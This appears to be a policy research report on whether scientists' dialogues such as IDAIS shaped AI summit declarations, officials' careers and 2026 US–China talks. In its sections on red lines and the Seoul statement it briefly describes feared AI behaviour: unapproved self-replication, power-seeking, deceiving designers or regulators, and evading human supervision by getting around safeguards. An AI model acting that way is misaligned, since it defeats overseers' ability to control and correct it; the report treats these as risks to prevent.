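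Suppose that a dialogue makes 10 demands and 6 of them appear in a government declaration. Suppose also that experts with no connection to the dialogue made 10 similar demands elsewhere, and 5 of those appear too. The dialogue might then explain only the difference of one demand, and even that could easily be luck. If each of the dialogue's demands had an independent 50% chance of appearing whatever the scientists did, at least 6 of the 10 would appear 38% of the time.

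The reliability of this comparison depends on how closely the two lists match. The subtraction understates the dialogue's influence if the outside experts asked for things that governments found easier to accept, or if those experts took some of their demands from the dialogue's published statements.

### What the scientists asked for

IDAIS had issued five statements by the end of 2026.

- **Oxford, October 2023.** IDAIS (2023) asked governments to register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governments would also monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Developers would have to satisfy regulators before deployment that their systems would not cross red lines, and any system that did cross one would face immediate shutdown, along with all its copies. The scientists wanted leading developers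 to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and they called for a global network of safety research and governance institutions.
- **Beijing, March 2024.** In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the scientists named five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval and help, take actions to gain undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious harm, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines. The scientists also proposed a penalty: a country would keep its access to global markets only if an international audit found that its AI rules met a common standard.
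- **Venice, September 2024.** The scientists proposed that governments agree on emergency plans, including "tripwires" and ways of reporting incidents. Developers of models above a set threshold would have to submit a safety case, which IDAIS defined as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. The scientists also wanted research into ways for governments to verify safety claims by developers and by each other, possibly with mechanisms built into AI chips.
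- **Shanghai, July 2025.** According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the scientists asked for safety assurance from developers, red lines that other countries could verify, and investment in AI that is safe by design. Much of this repeated earlier statements. The main change was that the scientists now described AI systems that undermine human control as something already happening.
- **London, April 2026.** The scientists asked governments to work together to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that unskilled attackers would gain some of the cyber capabilities of states within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

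Many of these demands are precise enough to help trace influence. A reader can check whether a declaration contains "at least one third", and few people would choose that figure independently. The scientists' general warnings about catastrophe are much less useful for this purpose, since hundreds of other people were giving the same warnings in 2023.

### How much reached the summit texts

The table compares 14 of the demands with six texts. Bletchley produced one declaration. Seoul produced a leaders' declaration with an annex on safety science, a ministers' statement, and a set of voluntary commitments by companies. The leaders' declaration and ministers' statement appear in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Paris and New Delhi each produced a broad statement. In the table, "general" means that a text covers the subject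 without the feature that sets the scientists' demand apart. "Distinctive" means that it includes that feature, even if the governments or companies promised less than the scientists wanted. Another reader might reasonably grade a few entries differently.

| Demand | First made at | Bletchley | Seoul leaders | Seoul ministers | Seoul companies | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
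| Register the most capable models | Oxford | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Independent audits or evaluations | Oxford | general | general | distinctive | distinctive | absent | general |
| Developers show regulators that a system is safe before deployment | Oxford | general | general | general | general | absent | absent |
| Shut down systems that cross red lines | Oxford | absent | absent | general | general | absent | absent |
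| Spend a third of AI research budgets on safety | Oxford | general | general | general | general | absent | absent |
| An international network for safety research | Oxford | distinctive | distinctive | distinctive | absent | absent | absent |
| No copying or self-improvement without human approval | Beijing | absent | absent | distinctive | absent | absent | absent |
| No power-seeking | Beijing | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
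| No help with weapons of mass destruction | Beijing | general | absent | distinctive | absent | absent | absent |
| No autonomous cyberattacks | Beijing | general | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| No deception of designers or regulators | Beijing | absent | absent | distinctive | absent | absent | absent |
| Emergency plans agreed between governments | Venice | absent | general | absent | absent | absent | absent |
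| Ways to verify safety claims across borders | Venice | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| AI that is safe by design | Shanghai | general | general | general | general | general | general |

No government or company adopted a distinctive version of the most burdensome demands, such as compulsory registration, a fixed share of research spending and forced shutdown. The last row shows why a general match is weak evidence of influence. Nearly everyone who writes about AI policy says that AI should be safe, and most of the texts in the table use similar wording, but the scientists first called for safe AI as a research programme in July 2025, after five of the six texts had appeared.

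Bletchley came four months before the Beijing demands, so it is also a useful baseline for them. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union said they were "especially concerned" about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or unintentional. Beijing's red lines on weapons and cyberattacks were more specific versions of concerns that governments had already put in writing.

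The ministers' statement from Seoul matches the scientists' proposals most closely. The scientists had made 11 of the 14 demands by then, and the statement includes 5 of those 11 in distinctive terms. Whether IDAIS deserves credit for any of the five depends on who had made similar proposals before.

### Earlier sources for the Seoul thresholds

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised at Seoul to identify thresholds at which the risks from an AI system would be severe unless reduced. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* described this as setting "red lines", a term the scientists had used in Beijing two months before but the ministers did not use. A developer whose system reaches one of the ministers' thresholds has to take precautions and may then carry on, while the scientists wanted red lines that no system would ever cross.

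The companies came closer to the scientists' idea. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 developers promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a system if they could not keep its risks below them. However, each company would set its own thresholds and judge for itself whether it had reached them, whereas the scientists wanted regulators to decide.

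The idea of thresholds was older than IDAIS. In September 2023 the British technology secretary asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Their answers appeared on 27 October, along with the UK Government's paper *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. The first of the paper's nine recommended practices was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company specifies risk thresholds in advance and commits to particular precautions at each one. Several companies were already doing this, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Anthropic had published such a policy in September.

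The claim that IDAIS gave governments the idea of risk thresholds therefore fails a hoop test, because British officials and companies were working on thresholds before the scientists first met. Britain then co-hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea, so the idea could have reached Seoul through the British government alone. The scientists might still have made thresholds more acceptable to some of the other countries, but there is no known evidence of that.

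The scientists also openly borrowed some ideas from companies. At Venice, four months after Seoul, they described their early-warning thresholds as a way to build on and harmonise existing voluntary commitments, such as responsible scaling policies. A researcher who compared only the Venice statement with later government texts could easily credit the scientists with an idea that came from companies.

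### Earlier sources for the other close matches

Four texts on AI risk came out within three days in the autumn of 2023. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and the Group of Seven (G7) leading democracies published a code of conduct for AI developers. The IDAIS scientists published their first statement on 31 October, and the Bletchley declaration followed on 1 November. The G7 (2023) leaders wrote that they looked forward to the British summit at Bletchley. All seven countries took part, so their officials arrived with agreed language on many of the same risks. All seven later joined the ministers' statement at Seoul too.

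The ministers were concerned about models that could help "non-state actors" develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons and "their means of delivery". Both phrases come from UN Security Council Resolution 1540, a 2004 measure against the spread of such weapons, which the ministers cited in the next sentence. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self replication risk* reported that the G7 had also warned in its code that AI could lower the barriers to weapons development for non-state actors. Both the Beijing and ministers' statements mention the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, but any diplomat working on the subject would have mentioned them.

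In their next paragraph, on loss of control, the ministers wrote that severe risks could come from systems that escape human supervision by getting around safeguards, by manipulating and deceiving people, or through "autonomous replication and adaptation" that no human has explicitly approved. That sentence covers two of the five Beijing red lines, but most of its parts have an earlier source.

Biden's executive order had already combined deception with the evasion of control. Its definition of a dangerous model included any that permits "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" (quoted in CNAS, 2023). The United States joined the ministers' statement, so American officials may simply have proposed a version of their own rule.

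*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a 2023 Alignment Research Center report by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, used the technical term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an AI system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges. The IDAIS scientists wrote "autonomous replication or improvement" in their Beijing statement, and a drafter working from that statement would more naturally have copied their wording. The G7 had also asked developers to watch for models that copied themselves or trained other models, so the risk was already in an official text more than four months before the Beijing meeting.

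Of all the wording shared by IDAIS and the summits, the phrase "without explicit human approval" is the best evidence that someone at the Seoul summit had read the Beijing statement. But two drafters could have arrived at it independently. Companies routinely copy their own models to run them on more computers, so anyone warning about replication has to exclude copying that people have authorised. Even if the ministers' staff did copy the phrase, they took a qualification from the scientists and attached it to a risk that governments had already recognised.

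The demand for independent audits has a similar history, since the G7 code had asked developers for independent external testing a day before the scientists published their demand. The case for influence is stronger for the international network, which the IDAIS scientists called for on 31 October 2023, a day before the countries at Bletchley resolved to support one. The leaders at Seoul later announced their ambition to build one. But delegations from 28 countries and the EU could hardly have added a new commitment overnight. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had also announced the British AI Safety Institute on 26 October, and once one country had such an institute, linking it to others was an obvious next step.

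| Distinctive match in the Seoul ministers' statement | Earlier official text |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluations | G7 code, 30 October 2023 |
| Self-replication | G7 code, 30 October 2023 |
| Help with weapons | US executive order and G7 code, 30 October 2023 |
| Deception to evade oversight | US executive order, 30 October 2023 |
| International network for safety research | Bletchley declaration, 1 November 2023, a day after the scientists' statement |

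Four of the five matches therefore had an official predecessor before IDAIS published anything, which leaves an excess of one. As in the invented example, a count that looked like substantial success falls to a single demand once researchers account for earlier proposals, and that demand also has a plausible source other than IDAIS.

Scientists may still have influenced the Seoul text. The Alignment Research Center's researchers are scientists, and their technical term appears in the statement by 27 governments. The term got there through research papers and contacts with companies and officials, and a dialogue between China and the West was not necessary.

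### Drafting and attendance

Governments have published almost nothing about who wrote which sentence of the summit texts. The host normally prepares a draft and sends it to the other delegations, so the most useful records would be the early British and South Korean drafts, with other countries' comments. A Seoul draft from before 11 March 2024, when the Beijing meeting ended, would show whether "without explicit human approval" was already in the text.

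IDAIS set out to influence the summits. In *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the organisers said one purpose of the first meeting was to "inform intergovernmental processes". Some participants were well placed to do so. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the signatories at Oxford included Karine Perset, then acting head of the AI division at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and Sana Khareghani, a former head of the British government's Office for AI. G7 leaders were working with the OECD on their AI process at the time.

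The guests at Bletchley also overlapped considerably with the Oxford signatories. The British government invited the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Future of Life Institute and Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, which all had members or staff among the signatories. But the hosts published the declaration on the first day of the summit, so guests who argued for stronger language in the sessions were too late to change it.

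Bengio had an earlier and more direct opportunity to influence the declaration. The UK Government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the summit, thanks an expert review panel that included Bengio and Paul Christiano, a co-author of the report on autonomous replication. The government said that the reviewers only offered comments and that the paper did not represent official policy. Even so, two scientists whose ideas resemble the later summit texts were advising the host before Bletchley, independently of IDAIS. If either of them influenced the declaration, it would probably have been the same without IDAIS.

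China's absence from the Seoul agreement complicates the claim that the dialogue produced the overlap in wording. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' account, reports that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented their red lines at the Beijing meeting. China attended the ministers' session in Seoul ten weeks later but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). China therefore did not endorse the official text that most resembles the Beijing red lines, although its government is the only one known to have heard the scientists present them at that meeting.

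China may have stayed out for reasons unrelated to the red lines. It had endorsed the Bletchley declaration, which was vaguer, and the Seoul process centered on a group of American allies and partners that was setting up its own network of safety institutes. But if the Beijing presentation had made Chinese officials much keener on such limits, they had an early chance to show it in Seoul.

### Paris and New Delhi

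The scientists' demands became more detailed after Seoul, while the governments' texts moved away from extreme risk. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025. It is mainly about access to AI, jobs, energy use, competition and the public interest. The governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments companies made there. They did not mention loss of control, weapons, dangerous capabilities or thresholds.

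Paris is the most informative case because the competing explanations lead to different predictions about it. If the scientists' statements had been a major reason for the safety language at Bletchley and Seoul, the Paris text should have contained at least as much of it. By then IDAIS had published three statements, compared with one or two before the earlier summits, and policymakers had joined the scientists in Venice to discuss the latest. Since the scientists' influence would have been as strong before Paris as before Seoul, it cannot explain why the two texts were so different.

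At Seoul, ministers had set themselves the goal of developing proposals on dangerous capabilities for consideration before the Paris summit, and companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by then. Governments left thresholds out of their next declaration, but some of this work went ahead. Experts met around the time of the summit to discuss how to set thresholds, and struggled to translate between those based on what a model can do and those based on how much harm it might cause, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's website. Thresholds also survived as company practice, where they had started. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, lists 12 developers with published policies, ten of which are among the 16 companies that signed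 at Seoul.

Scientists and their allies kept calling for red lines after the Paris summit. A month later, the World Economic Forum (2025) published a proposal for behavioural red lines against self-replication, breaking into computer systems and helping with weapons of mass destruction. It noted that IDAIS had explored a similar concept in Beijing. Four months after that proposal, the scientists in Shanghai called for red lines again.

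The United States and Britain both declined to endorse the Paris statement, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry and that excessive worry about safety would not win the future of AI. Neither protest against a weak safety text nor hostility to safety explains both refusals.

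The most obvious change between Seoul and Paris was the host. Britain called the first meeting an AI Safety Summit and invited governments to discuss frontier risks. At Seoul, South Korea and Britain added innovation and inclusivity as equal priorities. France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda, and India, which chaired the Paris meeting jointly with France, called its own event the AI Impact Summit. The host chooses the themes, runs the preparatory meetings and writes the first draft, and other governments seldom fight to add a subject the host has left out.

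The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 fits this pattern. India organised the summit around economic growth, access to computing power, skills and the use of AI in public services. The declaration's passage on secure and trusted AI relies on voluntary measures by industry and shared technical tools, with no red lines or thresholds. The IDAIS scientists' demands were left out even though the scientists still had access to the summits. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* describes a session on AI safety at the New Delhi summit where Stuart Russell, one of the four IDAIS conveners, spoke about the need for global coordination.

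The host's priorities probably determined whether extreme risks appeared in the text, and scientists could probably influence only the details, and only when the host was already interested. But four summits are too few to prove this, because other conditions also changed. Britain hosted or co-hosted the first two summits, when the 2023 warnings were still recent. Trump returned to office three weeks before Paris, so the American officials who had supported safety language at Seoul were gone. The number of endorsing countries also rose, and larger groups tend to agree on vaguer texts. Bletchley partly counters this last explanation, since China, India and Brazil all accepted a declaration there that mentioned catastrophic harm.

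If hosts matter this much, researchers should look for the scientists' influence earlier, when a government decides whether to host a summit and what it wants the summit to achieve. Britain decided in mid-2023 to hold a summit on AI safety, some months before IDAIS first met, so the dialogue could not have contributed to that decision.

### The report that governments commissioned

At Bletchley, governments also created their own source of scientific advice. On 2 November 2023, the countries at the summit agreed to support an independent, international report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. As host, Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it, according to the UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The report Bengio led became the International AI Safety Report.

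The interim version came out in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. Ministers there welcomed it as a contribution to a shared understanding of the evidence, and leaders said they intended to use such assessments "to guide and align our respective policies". Bengio and colleagues published the second full report on 3 February 2026, with the backing of more than 30 countries. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, it covers malicious use (including cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks), malfunctions (including possible loss of control) and effects on society.

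This makes it harder to trace a dialogue's influence on anything governments wrote after Bletchley. If a minister refers to AI systems that deceive their testers, the minister's staff could have taken the idea from an IDAIS statement or from a report that their own government helped commission and sent experts to advise on. The report is the more likely source in most cases, because officials have a reason to read a document their government has backed, and they can cite it without explaining why they were listening to a private group.

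Bengio's team assesses evidence and leaves policy recommendations out of the report, while the IDAIS scientists publish demands. A description of a risk in an official text could therefore come from either source. A specific demand would be much better evidence of the dialogue's influence, because it could not have come from the report. None of the six summit texts contains a specific demand, such as conditioning market access on an audit or requiring developers to spend a third of their research budget on safety.

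The report has not guaranteed that governments will write about extreme risk either. The 2026 edition came out about two weeks before the New Delhi summit and covered loss of control at length, but the declaration leaves it out. Governments that had paid for the evidence and endorsed the process behind it still let the host decide what the text said. The United Nations has since added its own scientific panel, whose first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Anyone who finds a phrase from a scientists' dialogue in a future UN text will have to check whether it came from that panel's report before crediting the dialogue.

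## Careers: dialogue participants in official roles

A participant who takes an official post can act on an idea from a dialogue even if no one copies it from a dialogue statement. Several people who attended AI dialogues have held official posts or advised governments. Whether they brought ideas from the dialogues into government depends on whether the dialogue or the post came first, and on what the post allowed them to do. Their careers follow four patterns.

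- A participant attends a dialogue and later takes a government post. Only this pattern fits the simple claim, and even then the government may have chosen the person for views he or she already held.
- An official leaves government and then joins a dialogue.
- A serving official attends, and can carry ideas in either direction.
- A participant sits on an advisory or international body that has no power to decide policy.

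The table gives the earliest dialogue and the main official role on public record for 15 participants. Most dates come from IDAIS's lists of signatories and Singer and colleagues' profiles of Chinese experts. "Advisory" means a person's only known official role is on an advisory body, whether the role or the dialogue came first.

| Participant | First dialogue on record | Official role | Pattern |
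|---|---|---|---|
| Fu Ying | Brookings–Tsinghua, October 2019 | Chinese vice foreign minister, before 2019 | Office first |
| John Allen | Brookings–Tsinghua, October 2019 | Commander of NATO and US forces in Afghanistan, before 2019 | Office first |
| Jack Shanahan | A US–China Track II series, about 2020 | First director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, before retiring | Office first |
| Colin Kahl | Brookings–Tsinghua, by April 2024 | US under secretary of defense for policy, in post in 2022 | Office first |
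| Sana Khareghani | IDAIS, October 2023 | Head of the UK Office for AI, before October 2023 | Office first |
| Karine Perset | IDAIS, October 2023 | Acting head of the OECD's AI division | Both at once |
| Ong Chen Hui | IDAIS, September 2024 | Assistant chief executive of a Singapore government agency | Both at once |
| Wei Kai | IDAIS, July 2025 | Director of a state-backed AI research institute, in post by September 2024 | Both at once |
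| Zeng Yi | IDAIS, October 2023 | Head of Beijing's municipal AI safety institute, from September 2024 | Dialogue first |
| Xue Lan | IDAIS, March 2024 | Chair of a science ministry advisory committee, in post in 2021 | Advisory |
| Yoshua Bengio | IDAIS, October 2023 | Chair of the International AI Safety Report, from November 2023 | Advisory |
| Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang | IDAIS, October 2023 | Advisers to the same report, by 2026 | Advisory |
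| Kwok-Yan Lam | IDAIS, March 2024 | Head of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which existed by May 2024 | Unclear |

Five people held office before they joined a dialogue, three held office while they took part, and five have had only advisory roles. Only Zeng went from a dialogue to running a public institution. Lam could belong to either of two groups, because he may have been running Singapore's institute when he signed the Beijing statement or may have taken charge soon afterwards. The UK government counted the institute among those already created by 21 May 2024, ten weeks after he signed.

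### Officials who joined dialogues

Kahl and Shanahan, who both connect Track II with the Lima statement, worked at the Pentagon before joining Track II talks. Shanahan joined around 2020, right after retiring, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). The South China Morning Post, reporting on the talks that Allen and Fu led, noted that Allen was a retired general.

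This pattern arises partly because senior American appointees usually leave when the presidency changes party. Many go to universities and think tanks, where dialogue organisers can recruit them. Kahl has posts at Stanford and Brookings. If a later president brought him back into government, he would also become an example of someone who attended a dialogue before taking office.

The cases of officials who attended while in post are harder to interpret. In the copy that CHAI published, Perset signed the first IDAIS statement without a job title, which suggests that she was not speaking for the OECD. Wei's institute belongs to a research academy under China's industry ministry, and he chairs a working group of the AI Industry Alliance. The alliance announced Chinese companies' safety commitments in December 2024, seven months before Wei signed an IDAIS statement in Shanghai. He may have taken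 ideas from Shanghai back to his work, but his signing cannot have prompted those commitments.

AI Safety in China reported that British government officials were among the 24 people who signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, but this was probably a mistake. The newsletter does not name any British official. IDAIS also lists 24 signatories for the Beijing meeting, and none of them had a British government post. The report could still be right if the organisers later replaced some of the names. In that case it would matter more than anything in the table, because Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit ten weeks later, and such an official could have put the phrase "without explicit human approval" into an early draft of the ministers' statement.

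### The one participant who took office later

Beijing's local government set up the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance on 3 September 2024, with Zeng in charge and Wei as his deputy, according to AI Safety in China. Zeng had attended the first IDAIS meeting 11 months earlier, so the order of events fits the simple claim.

The rest of Zeng's career fits this account less well, because his concern about AI safety predates the dialogue. He had signed the statement on extinction risk in May 2023, five months before IDAIS met, and was already the founding director of a Center for Long-term AI. He also sits on the national committee that Xue chaired, and he was a well-known advocate of AI safety when the city appointed him. His new post gave him limited power, since the institute appears to evaluate Chinese models and does not make rules for them.

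### Advisers without power to decide

Xue's case counts against the simple claim, because his committee told developers to keep AI under human control in September 2021, two and a half years before he first signed an IDAIS statement. He may have brought an established Chinese principle to the dialogue. Fu was also interested in the subject by 2019, when she led work on a set of principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable. Her dialogue with Brookings began that year.

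Bengio's appointment followed a dialogue by only two weeks. The first IDAIS meeting ran from 18 to 20 October 2023, according to Tsinghua AIR, and Britain announced on 2 November that he would lead the international report. He was already advising the British government before the Bletchley summit, so officials hardly needed IDAIS to bring him to their attention.

In March 2026 Bengio took on a second international role when the members of a new UN scientific panel on AI elected him co-chair, alongside the journalist Maria Ressa, according to the United Nations. The panel assesses evidence but does not set rules. Its remit excludes military AI, so Bengio cannot use it to advise on subjects such as nuclear command. *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists* (Li, 2026) profiled the panel's two Chinese members, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, before their appointment. Neither signed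 an IDAIS statement between 2023 and 2025. If IDAIS were a usual route to such appointments, one might have expected a better-known Chinese candidate such as Zeng, who had served on an earlier UN advisory body.

That earlier body shows that advisers can influence policy without the power to decide it. The UN secretary-general convened it in 2023, and it proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in its final report in 2024. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. Zeng was a member when he attended the IDAIS meetings in Beijing and Venice in 2024, so he could have passed on ideas he heard there. But he was one of many members, and no public record shows whose idea the panel was.

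The American government called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and forced a vote on its membership in February 2026, which it lost by 117 to 2, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The advisers' proposal had become an institution without the support of the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

### Limits of the count

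The table probably understates the number of serving officials, because published lists leave people out and serving officials have the most reason to stay off them. More than 20 experts attended the first IDAIS meeting, but Tsinghua AIR notes that only some of them signed the statement. According to CISS, more than 20 people took part in the Brookings–Tsinghua round of October 2021, and the table includes only two of them, Fu and Allen. Guest and colleagues suggested that organisers might announce only some participants' names so that others could attend and speak freely.

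The count also lacks a comparison group. Dialogue organisers and governments both choose prominent experts, so their choices would overlap even if dialogues had no effect on anyone's career. More than 2,600 people applied for the UN panel's 40 places, and about 1.5% succeeded. Researchers could compare the success rate of any IDAIS signatories who applied with that of equally distinguished applicants who had never attended a dialogue.

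The count does show that many participants already had access to officials when they joined, which makes it more plausible that they could pass on what they heard. It is less plausible that dialogues work mainly by producing new officials, since none of the 15 is known to have joined a national ministry after attending a dialogue.

A dialogue could still affect appointments without changing a participant's views. Signing a statement with three Turing Award winners might bring a scientist to the attention of a minister, who might then appoint the scientist to a committee. The dialogue would deserve some credit for what the scientist achieved there. Evidence for this would have to come from selection papers that mention the dialogue, or from officials who remember first hearing of the scientist because of it.

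### Views before and after a dialogue

A participant's later official role is much stronger evidence of the dialogue's influence when researchers can connect it to a change of mind. They would need a dated record of the participant's views before the dialogue, another from afterwards, and an official document that the participant drafted and that contains the new idea. The earlier record is essential because it shows who already held the idea. If ten participants later took government jobs and each wrote a duty to report AI accidents into a rule, but eight had publicly supported such a duty before the first meeting, the dialogue could have given the idea to at most two of them.

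Xue comes closest to such a sequence. He signed the Beijing red lines on 10–11 March 2024. In an interview on 19 March, he argued that countries had an obvious common interest in preventing loss of control, and that they could agree on global "bottom lines" for AI much as they had on safety rules for civil aviation. AI Safety in China judged that his remarks that month were probably his strongest public statements on the subject. By July he had led the drafting of the report that described AI safety as a global public good, a phrase the IDAIS scientists had used the previous October.

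No one seems to have recorded Xue's views on these questions shortly before the Beijing meeting, and he may have signed because he already agreed. His wording also suggests that he drew on the government's language, since China's UN ambassador had called safety a "bottom line" in July 2023. And the July report was not an official text. The case for influence would be far stronger if Xue had gone on to draft a ministry document containing the red lines and earlier drafts had lacked them.

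Researchers would also need each participant's own views, because people who sign a joint statement may not agree with all of it. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), signed both the Oxford and the Beijing statements, which asked for about a third of AI research spending to go to safety. Later in March 2024 he told a roundtable that the share should be at least 10 or 15%. A researcher who relied on his signature would overstate the share Zhang was likely to recommend to officials by a factor of two or three.

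Private meetings leave even less evidence. A former senior American official anonymously told DefenseScoop about an exercise in which an AI-enabled weapon from one imaginary country accidentally killed a pilot from another. The participants realised that neither country would believe it was an accident. The official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had preferred to discuss broad principles and now saw that they would have to discuss testing and investigations in detail. This account is specific and explains why people changed their minds. But it comes from one of the persuaders, who named none of the people persuaded, so nobody can check what those people thought beforehand or whether any of them later wrote policy.

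### Access and independence

The same careers also fit the opposite explanation, that governments place trusted people in dialogues to watch the other side or steer the conclusions. Singer and colleagues write that Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials, and that research priorities stay in line with national goals. BAAI, which co-hosted the Beijing meeting, is government-backed, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, and three of its leaders signed the red lines. Chinese officials also attended, which Today in the Markets called a sign of tacit official endorsement. American participants have close government ties too. Before the Track II meeting in Thailand in May 2024, the American team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials and arranged to see them again afterwards.

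Some participants do attend to monitor the foreigners. The former American official assumed that every meeting included someone assigned to collect information on the Americans, and did not mind. "We actually want to impart information," the official said, adding that a report sent through Chinese intelligence would get there faster. Soviet leaders may have learned of the Pugwash scientists' arguments in a similar way. A participant who attends only to report on the foreigners can still pass their proposals on to people with power.

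Defenders of Track II reply more broadly that an independent expert without access may have no effect on policy. According to the same official, former officials can "just go talk to our old colleagues and basically debrief over a beer". Singer and colleagues describe Chinese academics as main channels for policy ideas, often as advisers to senior leaders. Soviet scientists were likewise able to influence arms control because they had privileged access to their leaders.

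Participants' access to officials does not show that they influenced policy. The former American official also claimed that AI would probably not have been among the results of Biden and Xi's 2023 summit without Track II, because officials first had to become comfortable with the subject. Private conversations could plausibly have that effect, but no official has confirmed that one of these did. In China, the vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, gave a speech on AI governance two weeks after the IDAIS scientists presented their red lines in Beijing. Xue had chaired an advisory committee for Wu's ministry, and Zeng sat on it. Wu acknowledged that AI could threaten humanity's common interests but announced no new position. Two weeks is a short time for a ministry to change its policy, so the speech is only weak evidence that the presentation had no effect.

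Some evidence also suggests that the Chinese scientists were not just repeating their government's views. They signed demands for compulsory registration, forced shutdowns and international audits that went well beyond Chinese policy. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao said that AI would eliminate humanity "if we don't do anything", a much blunter warning than any in China's official documents. Xi publicly praised Yao's scientific work the same year, so Yao does not seem to have lost official favour by speaking out. A government might tolerate such statements because they commit it to nothing, but a government trying to steer the dialogue towards its own policy would gain little by planting them.

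Governments disagree about how close an expert can be to a state. When the General Assembly voted on the UN panel, Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. The UN requires panel members to serve in a personal capacity and to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might create a conflict. Dialogue organisers could ask for similar disclosures, including which officials each participant briefs before and after a meeting. They could seal these records for some years, and researchers could then use them to identify whom to interview and whose files to search.

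## Proposals recorded in advance: the 2026 Trump–Xi meetings

The 2026 meetings between Trump and Xi allow a test that avoids hindsight bias, because participants in the dialogues published dated proposals in May, July and September, before the governments announced most of their agreements. The record includes proposals that the governments did not adopt, so researchers cannot select only the successes.

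A proposal published before an official decision did not necessarily influence it. An expert who learns from a former colleague that officials are planning a hotline can recommend one in print and look influential a month later. Others may have no contacts and simply guess well. To distinguish influence from inside knowledge or good forecasting, researchers also have to ask how predictable each outcome was and what officials had already signalled.

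A list assembled after the outcome can also be selective, even when every item has an early date. This is a small worry for the May proposals, because AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected them soon after the Beijing summit, months before the governments agreed on anything specific.

### What the participants proposed

On 11 and 12 May, just before Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS proposed two ways to build on the Lima statement. First, other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, would join the pledge of human control, and the subject would go to the United Nations. Second, China and the United States would turn the principle into working procedures for assessing and controlling risk, with red lines both could accept. Britain and France had already made a similar pledge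 with the United States in 2022, so of the countries Sun named, only Russia would have been new to it.

Sun's colleague Xiao Qian wrote on 12 May that a sweeping framework for cooperation was unrealistic. Xiao recommended narrower measures: technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel scenario exercises, talks on terminology and risk frameworks, and ways for the governments to communicate about AI incidents.

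The newsletter also covered experts it did not link to either main dialogue. One of them, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, recommended incident reporting, crisis communication, early warning and exchanges on how to test models on 14 May. Cai's list is a useful comparison because it overlaps so much with Xiao's.

On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed that the presidents had agreed to start an official AI dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue, but Trump and Bessent had discussed it on television. Trump told Fox News that it was hard for competitors to agree on guardrails, though "we want to have some". Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

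The American participants gave their advice in the Brookings podcast of 1 July. Ryan Hass urged the governments to agree on an agenda before they met, which he thought they had failed to do in 2024. He considered AI-enabled cyber threats and threats to critical infrastructure the most pressing subjects. R. David Edelman added bioterrorism, but doubted whether Trump and Xi could discuss something so sensitive.

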